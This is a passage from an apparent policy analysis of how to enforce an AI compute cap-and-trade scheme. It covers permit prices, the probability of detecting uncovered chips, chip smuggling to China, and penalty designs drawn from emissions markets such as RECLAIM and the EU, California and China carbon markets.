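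Prices also do not all move in the same direction. Westenberg reports that older chips have become more expensive, whereas in most markets they would lose value every quarter. But IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* cites a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 fell by 10 percent in November. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX was seeing steep increases for large blocks of chips with fast networking, and decreases for blocks of fewer than about 5,000. If Musk is right, a developer planning a big training run and a company serving a small model face different markets, although both would buy the same permit.

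The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and other derivatives, faced the same lack of good prices when it asked for public comment in August 2026 on contracts tied to the cost of compute. According to Mondaq (2026), the commission described compute pricing as fragmented and opaque, with most deals made privately between two parties that don't report them. It cited estimates of the market's size from $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. It also asked whether exchanges should be able to offer contracts that pay out based on a price the commission can't verify.

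Platts, the S&P Global Energy brand that has long supplied reference prices for commodities, has begun to publish daily prices for renting capacity on four Nvidia chips. The prices cover capacity available on demand and cheaper capacity that the provider may interrupt. Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ* says that Platts collects them from specialised cloud companies and plans to add prices for future delivery. Prices for future delivery would be more useful for setting a penalty, because the penalty has to work in later years. A futures price two years ahead would show what traders expect compute to be worth under the announced cap, and the regulator could subtract estimated chip and power costs to get the expected permit price.

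At current rents, permits could cost far more than $4,000 in a scheme's first year. Developers will already own their chips when the scheme opens, and switching one off doesn't recover what they paid for it. Suppose idling an H100 saves only $2,000 a year in power and upkeep. An owner who can rent it out for $24,000 a year would pay up to $22,000 for a permit. At a detection probability of 25 percent, the fine would have to be $88,000 a unit instead of $16,000. The permit price would be lower if owners could rent their spare chips to customers outside the scheme. It would also fall in later years as chips wore out and owners bought no more than they had permits for.

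### Plan A's permit prices

Plan A in *AI 2040* includes a permit price for robots rather than compute, of around $200,000 each in 2032. This is a forecast of what such a cap would do, since *AI 2040* presents the effects of its recommendations as predictions. One reviewer who largely endorses the plan thinks the figure is too low given the plan's own assumptions, which include American output growing by more than 80 percent a year.

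Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the plan, under which the US government would pay most of its "compute and robot permit fees" to all American adults as a dividend. Rodriguez and Cox also describe a dividend funded by compute cap-and-trade. Neither source gives a price per unit of compute, but the plan's other numbers put a rough limit on it.

The dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032, which comes to about $12 trillion for some 270 million adults. If this is more than half of the fees, the government collects less than $24 trillion. Selling permits for all 80 million robots under the American cap at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion. That leaves less than $8 trillion for 5 billion compute permits, or under $1,600 each. (If the caps include machines built in earlier years and only three-quarters of the permits are new, the limit is about $3,200.)

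A price of $1,600 is far below $200,000, but compute should also be much cheaper by 2032. If an H100-equivalent costs $30,000 in 2026, which is Bornstein and Bedi's figure for the chip, and performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, it will cost about $2,700 in 2032. The permit would increase that cost by more than half. It is also a permit to build the chip, so it lasts as long as the chip does, while the invented permits last a year.

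The same arithmetic is a problem for the reviewer's objection. Robot permits alone, at $300,000 each, would raise $24 trillion, so either compute permits would be almost free or the dividend would be less than half of the fees.

### When permit prices jumped in Los Angeles

A permit price can also rise faster than anyone can revise a forecast. The best-known case is the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM), which the air-quality regulator for greater Los Angeles opened in 1994. It capped emissions of nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides from several hundred power plants, refineries and factories. The regulator issued plenty of permits at first and reduced the number each year. Permits were cheap for most of the 1990s, and many companies put off installing pollution controls.

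By 2000, the cap had come down to roughly the level of actual emissions. Then California ran short of electricity. Old gas-fired power plants around Los Angeles ran for far more hours than usual and needed far more permits. New pollution controls would have taken many months to install, and the rules hadn't allowed companies to save permits from the years of surplus. Permits for nitrogen oxides cost around $4,000 a ton in 1999 and averaged roughly ten times as much in 2000.

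The power companies could afford permits at $40,000 a ton. That price adds $20 to the cost of each megawatt-hour for a plant that emits one pound of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, and wholesale electricity in California often sold for more than $100 a megawatt-hour that year. As in the compute example, the permit price depended on how much the last permitted unit was worth to its user, and a power shortage had greatly increased that value.

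Many power plants exceeded their permits, and they were the main reason that emissions of nitrogen oxides in 2000 were nearly a fifth higher than that year's permits allowed. One generating company, AES, agreed to pay about $17 million to settle the regulator's case against it. The episode isn't a clean test of whether companies weigh fines against permit prices, because the state also needed the plants to keep running to avoid blackouts. But it shows how quickly a fine can become inadequate. A penalty set at twice the 1999 permit price would have been about a fifth of the price a year later.

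In 2001, the regulator took the large power plants out of the general market and ordered them to install pollution controls. It charged them $7.50 a pound ($15,000 a ton) for emissions beyond their permits and spent the money on reductions elsewhere. The fee worked as a price ceiling for those plants. Permit prices for the remaining companies fell sharply with the biggest buyers gone and the electricity crisis easing.

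The regulator at least knew which plants had exceeded their permits and by how much, because the largest sources had to measure their emissions continuously.

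## Estimating the chance that uncovered compute is found

The Los Angeles regulator could detect most violations by reading a meter, but a compute regulator has to search for uncovered chips and will miss some. The fine it needs is the permit price divided by the probability of detection, π. If the regulator believes π is 25 percent when it is actually 12.5 percent, its $16,000 fine is half as large as it should be.

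### What goes into the probability

The regulator can estimate π more easily in parts:

π = a × d × c

The chance that a developer pays for uncovered compute at a site in a given year is a × d × c, where a is the share of sites the regulator audits that year, d is the chance that an audit finds the uncovered compute, and c is the chance that the developer pays for what the audit finds. If the regulator audits half of all sites, an audit has a 50 percent chance of finding the uncovered compute, and the regulator collects on every finding, that chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 25 percent.

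The last factor is easy to forget because it depends on courts rather than inspectors. If courts dismissed one case in five, π would drop to 20 percent, and the fine needed at a $4,000 permit price would rise to $20,000. The regulator would have to audit 62.5 percent of sites to bring π back to 25 percent.

Averaging π over all sites can make the fine too low, because the developer chooses where to leave compute uncovered. Suppose π is 40 percent at sites on the regulator's register and 10 percent at sites that aren't on it. A regulator that used the midpoint, 25 percent, would set a fine of $16,000. But a developer with an unregistered site would expect to pay $1,600 a unit in fines and would save $4,000. Deterring it takes a fine of $40,000, or $30,000 if an unregistered site costs an extra $1,000 a unit to run. The regulator should therefore base the fine on the lowest π that a developer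 can reach without spending more than it saves.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides an auditor's job in a similar way. Auditors must check that the compute they can see does what the company claims, and that no compute lies outside their view. Lifland, one of Plan A's authors, thinks nearly every proposal for slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, needs both checks, because a company could defeat any such proposal with unmonitored compute. He has medium confidence in this argument.

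Employees can also reveal uncovered compute. Scientists advising the United Nations list whistleblower protection alongside audits, software records and hardware checks as ways to verify what developers do. If the hypothetical regulator's audits find 25 percent of uncovered compute and employees report 20 percent, independently of the audits, the combined chance of detection is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8, or 40 percent, and a $10,000 fine is enough.

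### Looking back at past years

So far, each year's compute has faced one audit. If developers must keep records of what they ran, next year's auditors can also find this year's violation, and so can the auditors after them. With five yearly audits, each with a 25 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

and the fine needed at a $4,000 permit price falls from $16,000 to about $5,200.

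This optimistically assumes that audits are independent. An audit may fail by chance, but it may also fail because the inspectors' method can't find that kind of compute, in which case it will fail again next year. The table compares the two cases. In the second, no audit can find half of all uncovered compute, and an audit always finds the other half. Both cases start with the same 25 percent chance of detection.

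| Yearly audits that can find the same use | Chance, fresh draws | Fine needed | Chance, half out of reach | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $16,000 | 25% | $16,000 |
| 2 | 44% | $9,100 | 38% | $10,700 |
| 3 | 58% | $6,900 | 44% | $9,100 |
| 5 | 76% | $5,200 | 48% | $8,300 |
| 10 | 94% | $4,200 | 50% | $8,000 |

Even the right-hand columns overstate the regulator's chance of finding uncovered compute, because they assume that the developer doesn't know which half is out of reach. A developer that knows will leave only that half uncovered, and extra years of records won't help the regulator find it. A regulator would learn more from trying a new audit method on old records than from repeating the same method.

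Catching violations in later audits also delays the penalty. A developer that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year cares less about a fine it may pay in four years, so the fine needed to deter it with five audits rises from $5,200 to about $6,000. Charging interest from the date of the violation removes the need for this increase, but it does not help deter a developer that expects to be bankrupt, or to have won the race, before the fourth audit. The law also has to allow fines for old violations, and the general time limit for civil fines in US federal law is five years.

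The most useful records are those kept by someone other than the developer. Cloud companies already log which chips a customer used, for how many hours and with how much power, because they bill for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as ready for regulators to use. But each company's records cover only its own customers and leave out chips that developers own themselves.

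### Checking at purchase or at use

A regulator can require a permit when a company makes or buys a chip, or when somebody runs it. Growiec and his co-authors argue for permits before the build-up by comparing them with a capital tax, under which owners might evade payment, misstate what their machines are worth or move them abroad. They don't discuss permits to use compute, so their argument doesn't settle which kind of permit is easier to enforce.

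Yearly permits give a developer a new opportunity to cheat every year, and an auditor may be the only other party who sees the cheating. A purchase permit gives the developer one opportunity, and the seller also has records of the sale and a licence it could lose. Suppose a chip lasts five years and a permit to buy it costs $20,000, five times the yearly permit price of $4,000. If matching sellers' records against permits exposes 80 percent of purchases made without one, the fine has to be $25,000, or 1.25 times the permit price. Yearly permits with 25 percent detection need a fine of four times the price.

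According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips to register and accept inspections. Customers would also need the government's permission to resell chips. The essay compares this to American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, and argues that chips would be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. Its guess is that chips would cost a few percent more. Some similar checks already exist. In January 2026, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check who their customers are and to vouch for those customers' physical security.

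The resale rule matters because small losses add up. If the regulator loses track of 2 percent of chips each time they change hands, it will have lost track of almost 8 percent after four sales. Purchase permits don't cover chips that predate the scheme or compute that a developer rents abroad. A permit to use compute can cover both if the law says so, but then somebody has to check use every year. The United Nations' advisers describe an arrangement in which a developer notifies its government before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access.

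Using both checks catches more unpermitted chips than using either alone. If 80 percent are found at purchase and a later audit finds 25 percent of the rest, the chance that an unpermitted chip is found is 85 percent.

Neither check needs to extend to ordinary electronics for now. Astral Codex Ten cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and home computers. Plan A would reconsider leaving them out if production of consumer devices were on track to double.

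### Three estimates of what auditors could achieve

The highest published figure comes from Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's introduction to the plan reports an estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The estimate is for a scenario in which the United States and China both sign the deal, AI research is public, and America, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, makes only good choices. A single country that imposed a cap on reluctant companies should expect to find a smaller share.

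The 98.5 percent also shouldn't be used as π in the formula, because it includes chips that most owners will declare without any search. Suppose owners try to keep 3 percent of all chips off the register. Inspectors then need to find only half of those chips to account for 98.5 percent overall, so the chance of detection is 50 percent. If owners try to keep back 10 percent, the same coverage means that inspectors find 85 percent of the hidden chips. If owners keep back 1.5 percent, inspectors reach that coverage without finding any. In the invented country, which had 1.25 million H100-equivalents before the cap, the missing 1.5 percent is 18,750 units, nearly as many as the developer in the example leaves uncovered.

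*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has a more detailed proposal for compute that auditors can see, based on verified compute disclosures. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen also co-wrote Plan A. Under their proposal, an AI company would log the chip-hours, chip type, time and user for every job it runs, and for most jobs the model or data as well. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs by purpose using both AI and human reviewers, and estimate how much of its compute sat idle.

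The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. In one hypothetical disclosure, 64 percent of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19 percent goes to serving customers, and 7 percent is idle. Each report would also give the conversion rates between chips, an estimate of the error, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects picked at random from those the company says don't advance capabilities.

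Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version would work against a company with a strong reason to cheat. They argue that extra measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under heavy pressure. Two of the weaknesses they worry about most are compute from outside the company and misclassified research. Misclassification matters only under a cap that treats training and other uses differently.

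Because the 6 percent error is a margin on an amount of compute, the chance of detection depends on the size of the violation. If the error applied to the invented developer's total, the auditor could be wrong by 6,000 units out of 100,000. The auditor would notice a gap of 20,000 units but might miss one of 5,000, which would save the developer $20 million a year. So a regulator that relies on disclosures needs another way to catch small violations, or must accept them and set the cap a little lower.

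Disclosures could also raise c, the chance that a finding has consequences for the company. Dean and Larsen would start by putting them in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, then move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial statements. They expect chief executives and boards would then investigate their own companies to make sure they weren't signing something false.

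Checks built into hardware are further from being ready for use. Ansari rates 20 of them on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Besides billing records, regulators could already use electricity meters to spot large AI sites, though nobody has published that method's false-alarm rate. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work has reached 95 percent accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperate, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators who try to fool it.

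Even software that is 95 percent accurate could give inspectors many false alarms. Suppose a cap covers only training, and 2 percent of the jobs that companies declare as something else are really training. Software that is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job would flag 6.8 percent of these declared jobs, and only 28 percent of the flagged jobs would be violations. Inspectors would have to investigate the flagged jobs before fining anyone.

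A meter on the chip would come closest to what Los Angeles had. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. If work had begun when the paper came out in April 2026, enough chips would have meters some time between late 2031 and 2034. The scientists advising the United Nations found that experts disagreed even more about hardware checks strong enough for rival states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Ansari argues for a lower standard, under which a meter doesn't have to resist every attack as long as tampering leaves evidence. That seems sensible for a domestic cap, because the law can treat a broken meter as a violation.

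### Chips that reached China anyway

American export controls provide the closest thing to a real record of detection for AI chips. Since 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but many have arrived anyway. The median estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that traders diverted about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI. That was roughly 6 percent of China's compute for running models and 10 percent of its compute for training them. The think tank's estimates ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.

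Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* describes reports that the illegal chip trade continued through 2025, involving several billion dollars or at least tens of thousands of chips, and judges it unlikely to have reached millions of chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, September 2026) found from trade and company records that restricted chips were still getting through, and examined the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of the company Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. These import and purchase totals may overlap, and nobody has shown what share of the chips, if any, went to China illegally.

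The authorities have caught much less. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced one of the largest cases, in which a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Officials seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

Dividing the value of the chips caught by the value of the estimated total gives a first guess at π. At $30,000 a chip, 140,000 chips cost $4.2 billion, and the $160 million in the Texas case is about 4 percent of that. If the true total were 10,000 chips, the share would be 53 percent, and if it were 300,000, the share would be under 2 percent. The two figures also cover different periods, since the Texas case ran from late 2024 into 2025, and other prosecutions would add to the amount caught. Without knowing how much went undetected, we can say little about the detection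 rate.

Prices can also be used to estimate the chance of getting caught. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that a server rack with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips sold in China for as much as $489,000, about 50 percent more than in the United States. That premium has to cover a trader's expected losses from getting caught. BIS can fine a violator roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, and criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation. Suppose a trader buys a rack for $325,000 and sells it for $490,000, and if caught loses the rack and pays twice its sale value. The trader breaks even when the chance of getting caught is about 11 percent. Since the trade continued, traders presumably thought the chance was lower, or didn't expect to pay the maximum.

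Traders had some reason not to expect the maximum fine. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for about $1.1 billion of sales to the Chinese company Huawei, which BIS said broke its rules. BIS called this its largest standalone administrative penalty, meaning one outside any wider criminal or multi-agency settlement. The fine was 27 percent of the sales, while the law allowed 200 percent, though BIS said it was still more than twice Seagate's profit on them. If the fine were 27 percent of sales, the trader in the example would break even at a 26 percent chance of getting caught. The same price premium is therefore consistent with quite different beliefs about detection, depending on the penalty that traders expect. Many traders also live where American courts can't reach them, so even a large fine would matter little to them.

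A compute regulator can't just copy these export figures, which could be wrong for a domestic cap in either direction. American inspectors have no right to enter a data centre in China, while a domestic regulator could visit every registered site and would deal with a few large, known companies, which suggests a higher π. On the other hand, a smuggled chip has to cross borders and leaves a trail of sellers and shipping papers, whereas a developer that breaks a cap may be running chips it bought legally years ago. I would treat the export figures as a reason not to assume a high π, but not as an estimate of it.

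### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could legally rent them in another country. ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute makes up about a fifth of China's total, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It describes these numbers as illustrative.

BIS issued a rule against the practice on 16 November, effective three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Subsidiaries count as Chinese if their ultimate parent company is, and intermediaries that knowingly serve Chinese firms count too. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is headquartered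 in the United States and the exporter reports the sales monthly. The rule exempts compute used only to rank or recommend content and, for now, data centres in the United States.

Two of its features would suit a compute cap. First, a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers is treated as potentially in violation, so it can't avoid suspicion by refusing to answer. Second, existing providers that fail to get a licence within 90 days face restrictions on future chips. Data centres need new chips to stay in business, and the government can withhold them without waiting years to collect a fine.

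The auditors' task is also smaller than the size of the market suggests. About 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. Some companies acted before the rule existed. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

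ChinaTalk breaks the rule's effect into parts much like those of π: how much rented compute the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves, and how much leaks through anyway. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops delays China's access to frontier-scale compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Uncertainty about the share stopped explains about half the spread in the model's results.

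Much of that uncertainty is about whether anyone will enforce the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to apply it. Critics accuse the commerce secretary of stalling earlier action on chip diversion. A week after the rule came out, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as its chief during a scandal over diverted chips. ChinaTalk now considers enforcement an open question. If Commerce doesn't act on what it finds, c and π are both zero, however good the records from Johor are.

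## Setting a penalty that exceeds the permit price

A regulator that expects to find a quarter of uncovered compute must also choose the form of the penalty. The fines in the invented example are all fixed sums per unit. The law could instead make a violator surrender the missing permits and pay a fine, or surrender several permits for each one missing. The form matters because permit prices will change after the law passes, and a fixed fine won't change with them.

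### Three forms of penalty

A fixed fine φ deters a hidden violation, as before, if it is at least p/π.

Many pollution markets add a make-good rule. When auditors catch a violator, it pays the fine and also surrenders the missing permit, so it never keeps the money it saved. The fine can then be smaller:

π(φ + p) ≥ p, so φ ≥ p(1 − π)/π

The third form has no cash amount. A violator surrenders m permits for each one missing, which costs it m·p:

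π·m·p ≥ p, so m ≥ 1/π

The permit price cancels out. With a detection probability of 25 percent, the minimums are:

| Penalty for each uncovered unit | Minimum | Permit price $4,000 | Permit price $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | p/π | $16,000 | $24,000 |
| Fine plus make-good | p(1 − π)/π | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| m permits for each one missing | 1/π | 4 | 4 |

Suppose lawmakers choose the $4,000 column and the price then rises to $6,000. Under the fixed fine, an evader still expects to pay $4,000 per unit, and so gains $2,000 on each. The make-good rule raises the expected penalty to $4,500, which cuts the gain to $1,500. Only the four-permit rule still deters evasion. None of the three rules protects against a wrong estimate of π. If auditors catch 20 percent of evasion instead of 25 percent, the four-permit penalty has to rise to five permits.

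The make-good rule also offsets compute used above the cap, because the regulator deducts the missing permits from the developer's next allocation and so reduces next year's total, which a fine alone does not do. The rule recovers only what auditors find, 5,000 of every 20,000 uncovered units in the example. But because the developer replaces the permits at next year's price, it gains if the price falls. Without a fine, a developer that admits a shortage when permits are $4,000 and replaces them at $3,000 saves $1,000 a unit, even if the regulator catches it every time.

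Making violators surrender several permits for each uncovered unit can leave other developers short of permits. If auditors found 20,000 uncovered units in the invented country, a four-permit rule would remove 80,000 permits from a market of 1 million. The regulator can avoid this by selling three of every four surrendered permits back to the market, or by instead charging cash equal to four times the permit price for each uncovered unit.

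A price-linked cash penalty needs a reference price. Suppose the monthly average price moves between $3,000 and $6,000 over a year, and the yearly average is $4,000. Four times the yearly average is $16,000, which isn't enough to deter a developer that would have had to buy permits at $6,000. Stranlund and Chavez (2000), in *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement*, suggest using the highest monthly average instead. They warn that this works less well where trades are rare and prices vary widely, or where a large company can influence the price and therefore its own penalty. Both problems are likely in a market with a handful of frontier developers. The reference price should also come from the year of the violation, with interest, because otherwise a developer could gain if prices fell before the audit.

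Two American bills that never became law tied penalties to the permit price. The EPA's Clear Skies proposal of 2003 would have charged three times the latest auction price and also deducted the missing permit. That adds up to about four permits, enough to deter violations at a 25 percent chance of detection. A 2009 climate bill would have charged twice the market price, which on its own requires a 50 percent chance. A multiple below 1/π, where π is the probability of detection, fails to deter violations at any permit price.

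### One penalty for a shortage and another for a false report

The minimums above are for a developer that hides its shortage. Stranlund and Chavez worked out penalties for when a company can also report its shortage. In their model, every company reports its pollution, and the regulator knows how many permits each company holds. A company that reports a shortage automatically pays φ for each missing permit. If an audit finds unreported units of pollution, the company pays φ plus an extra fine g on each.

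With flat fines, companies comply fully if two conditions hold:

φ ≥ p

π(φ + g) ≥ p

For buying a permit to be a developer's cheapest option, the fine for an admitted shortage must exceed the permit price, and the expected fine for a hidden shortage must at least match it. Suppose a permit costs $4,000, hidden shortages are detected 25 percent of the time, and the fine is $5,000 for a shortage plus $11,000 for a false report. Admitting a shortage then costs $1,000 more than a permit, while hiding one carries an expected fine of 25 percent of $16,000, or $4,000, which just meets the second condition.

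The invented figures below show what happens when the regulator raises only the fine for an admitted shortage and keeps the extra fine for a false report at $11,000.

| Fine for an admitted shortage | Expected cost of hiding it | Cost of a permit | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,500 | $3,625 | $4,000 | Admit the shortage |
| $3,900 | $3,725 | $4,000 | Hide it |
| $5,500 | $4,125 | $4,000 | Buy the permit |

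In the middle row, the regulator has become stricter, but developers that used to report their shortages no longer do, so the regulator has to find them itself.

Stranlund and Chavez show that requiring reports saves audits only because of the extra fine for false reports, g, which lowers the necessary detection probability from p/φ to p/(φ + g). Suppose the scheme covers 40 developers, the permit price p is $4,000, φ and g are both $8,000, and an audit costs $2 million and always exposes a violation. Without the extra fine, the regulator has to audit half of the developers each year, for $40 million. With it, the regulator has to audit only a quarter, for $20 million. The saving grows with the permit price, so the extra fine becomes more valuable as the cap tightens.

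The extra fine is harder to apply when an auditor can't tell a deliberately false report from a mistake, and developers can easily make mistakes when converting chip-hours to H100-equivalents. The law could let developers correct a report and pay only the lower fine, as long as they do so before they learn whom the regulator will audit. If the deadline were later, developers would wait to find out whether they were being audited before admitting to a false report.

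### Whether to tolerate some evasion

To save money, a regulator might do fewer audits and accept some compute not covered by permits. It could still keep actual compute on target by issuing fewer permits. Stranlund (2007), in *The regulatory choice of noncompliance in emissions trading programs*, asked whether this would be cheaper than full compliance, counting the costs of both auditing and collecting fines. Collecting fines is expensive because the government has to gather evidence that will stand up in court, and companies spend money contesting the fines.

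The answer depends on whether the penalty rises with the violation. Take the rising penalty from the earlier example, which starts at $12,000 and adds 40 cents with each uncovered unit. At a permit price of $4,000, full compliance requires a detection probability of 33 percent. If the regulator tolerates 10,000 uncovered units per developer, 25 percent is enough, because by then the marginal penalty has reached $16,000. It saves a quarter of its audits but has fines to collect. With a penalty that starts at φ and rises by γ per unit, Stranlund finds that full compliance is cheaper when

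β·φ² ≥ γ·μ

where β is the cost of collecting a dollar in fines and μ is what it would cost to make detection certain at one developer. If collecting a dollar costs 10 cents, full compliance is cheaper in the example unless μ is above $36 million a year.

Under a flat penalty, the necessary detection probability is p/φ whether developers leave one unit uncovered or 10,000. A regulator that tolerates violations therefore does as many audits as one that prevents them, and also has to collect fines.

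This gives Stranlund his main result, that a flat penalty with full compliance beats any rising penalty with tolerated violations. Suppose ten developers each leave 10,000 units uncovered under the rising penalty. They owe $350 million a year in expected fines, which cost $35 million to collect. The regulator could keep auditing at 25 percent, issue 100,000 more permits and switch to a flat penalty just above $16,000, about what developers already owe on their last uncovered unit if caught. Actual compute would stay the same, with no fines to collect. In 2007, Stranlund knew of no emissions trading programme that used a rising penalty, although most of the theory assumed one.

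The result doesn't rule out heavier penalties for repeat offenders, which Christoph proposes for compute permits. But the fine for a first offence has to be high enough to deter on its own, because a developer in a race may need to exceed its permits for only one year. If the first fine is $8,000 a unit and the second is $32,000, a developer facing a 25 percent chance of detection expects to pay only $2,000 a unit until auditors first catch it.

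Stranlund assumes that audits make no errors and that no company can move the permit price, both doubtful for AI. He also sees one possible reason to tolerate violations. If cutting pollution turns out to be much more expensive than expected, companies can pay the penalty instead, so the penalty limits the cost of the cap. A penalty that always exceeds the permit price removes that limit, which may be what the regulator wants if the cap is meant to limit dangerous training runs. A regulator that does want to limit costs can sell extra permits at a published price, so that the extra compute is at least recorded.

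### What emissions programmes charge

Emissions markets have used all three forms of penalty. The table gives the lowest chance of detection at which each penalty would deter a hidden violation, assuming the penalty applies to hidden violations.

| Programme | Penalty for each missing permit | Permit price | Detection needed | Compliance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sulphur dioxide | $2,581 in 1998 ($5,200 in 2026), plus make-good | $100–200 in 1998 | 8% at 1998 prices | All facilities in 2022 |
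| EU carbon | €100, now roughly €130 with inflation, plus make-good | €73 in April 2026 | About 36% | Over 99% of permits due from shipping in its first year |
| California carbon | Four permits | $29 in May 2026 | 25% | Nearly complete |
| China carbon | Since 2024, five to ten times the market price, plus make-good | Roughly ¥40–100 since 2021 | 9–17% | About 99.5% of permits due for 2019–2020 |

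The American penalty is the simplest. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* sets it at $2,000 a ton in 1990 dollars and requires the polluter to pay without waiting for a demand. EPA (2025) adjusted it to $5,053 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. The law also requires a continuous monitor on every unit. If a monitor's data are missing and the owner can't supply a satisfactory substitute, the EPA treats the unit as having run without pollution controls for as long as the data are missing. A compute law could copy this rule by charging a data centre as if every installed chip had run at full use whenever its logs stop.

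Stranlund and Chavez calculated that at 1998 prices, even an 8 percent chance of detection would have made compliance worthwhile, and the monitors made the real chance far higher. Every facility also held enough permits in 2022, according to EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023), but this is weaker evidence because permits had become almost worthless. EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025) lists a single bidder, who bought 250,000 permits at a cent each, and EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) records no bids. A much smaller penalty would presumably have produced the same compliance. Late 2005 was a harder test because the price reached about $1,600 and the penalty was only about twice as high. Compliance stayed close to perfect, but continuous monitors gave polluters little chance of hiding their emissions.

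Europe's penalty is much closer to its permit price. *Article 16 Penalties* of the EU's carbon-market directive sets a fine of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation on permits issued since 2013, and the violator still owes the missing permits. Permits traded at €72.85 on 10 April 2026, according to S&P Global's *European carbon prices hover near Eur73/mt as policy jitters ease* (2026). Prices had fallen 29 percent over three months early in the year, according to ESMA's *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026). A 41 percent rise would reverse that fall, and a fixed fine set less than 41 percent above the permit price would then no longer deter violations.

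Almost all European polluters calculate their emissions from fuel and materials instead of measuring them continuously, according to *The Economics of Enforcing Market-Based Pollution Control* (Stranlund, 2011). This makes false reports more of a concern, but the €100 penalty doesn't cover them all. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the penalty doesn't apply when a company surrendered enough permits to match its verified report and the authorities later find that the report was too low. Member states have to set their own penalties for those cases. The €100 therefore serves mainly as φ, the fine for an open shortage, and g varies by country. High surrender rates, such as the more than 99 percent for shipping in MLex's *EU carbon market drives sharp fall in power-sector emissions, report says* (2025), show that companies cover the emissions they report.

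California requires four permits for every one missing, the same multiple as in the invented example, and returns three of the four to the market. The cost of a violation therefore rises and falls with the permit price. At the May 2026 auction that price was $28.81 (von Kaenel 2026, *California carbon market rises slightly before pivotal CARB vote*), only 87 cents above the state's minimum, so California's compliance record comes from a market with little scarcity. An older American programme for nitrogen oxides took three permits for each missing one, which requires a detection probability of 33 percent to deter violations.

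China's national emissions market is the clearest example of why a regulator needs to look at both kinds of violation. When it opened in 2021, the maximum fine for failing to surrender permits was ¥30,000, whatever the size of the shortage. A power company 100,000 tonnes short would have saved about ¥5 million by not buying permits at the prices of the time, more than 160 times the maximum fine. Yet companies surrendered about 99.5 percent of the permits they owed for 2019 and 2020. Free permits covered most of their emissions, the regulator could deduct any shortage from the next allocation, and the state owned many of the companies.

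Companies in China's carbon market cheated by misreporting their emissions. Power plants calculated much of their carbon output from laboratory tests of their coal. In March 2022, the environment ministry publicly named four consulting and testing companies for falsified or badly flawed work, including altered test reports. A company that under-reports its emissions appears to owe fewer permits and can surrender all of them, so falsification makes the surrender rate look better. New rules in 2024 raised the fine for a permit shortage to between five and ten times the market price, and the fine for false data to between five and ten times the illegal gain where that gain is large.

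A new compute cap would probably start out more like the Chinese and European markets than the American one, because chips don't yet have trustworthy meters. Its regulator shouldn't take a high surrender rate as proof that developers are staying under the cap.

### Fines in AI law

Existing AI laws don't cap compute, so their fines weren't designed to exceed a permit price, but a lawmaker drafting a compute cap may well borrow from them. California's SB 53 has penalties of up to $1 million, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026). New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

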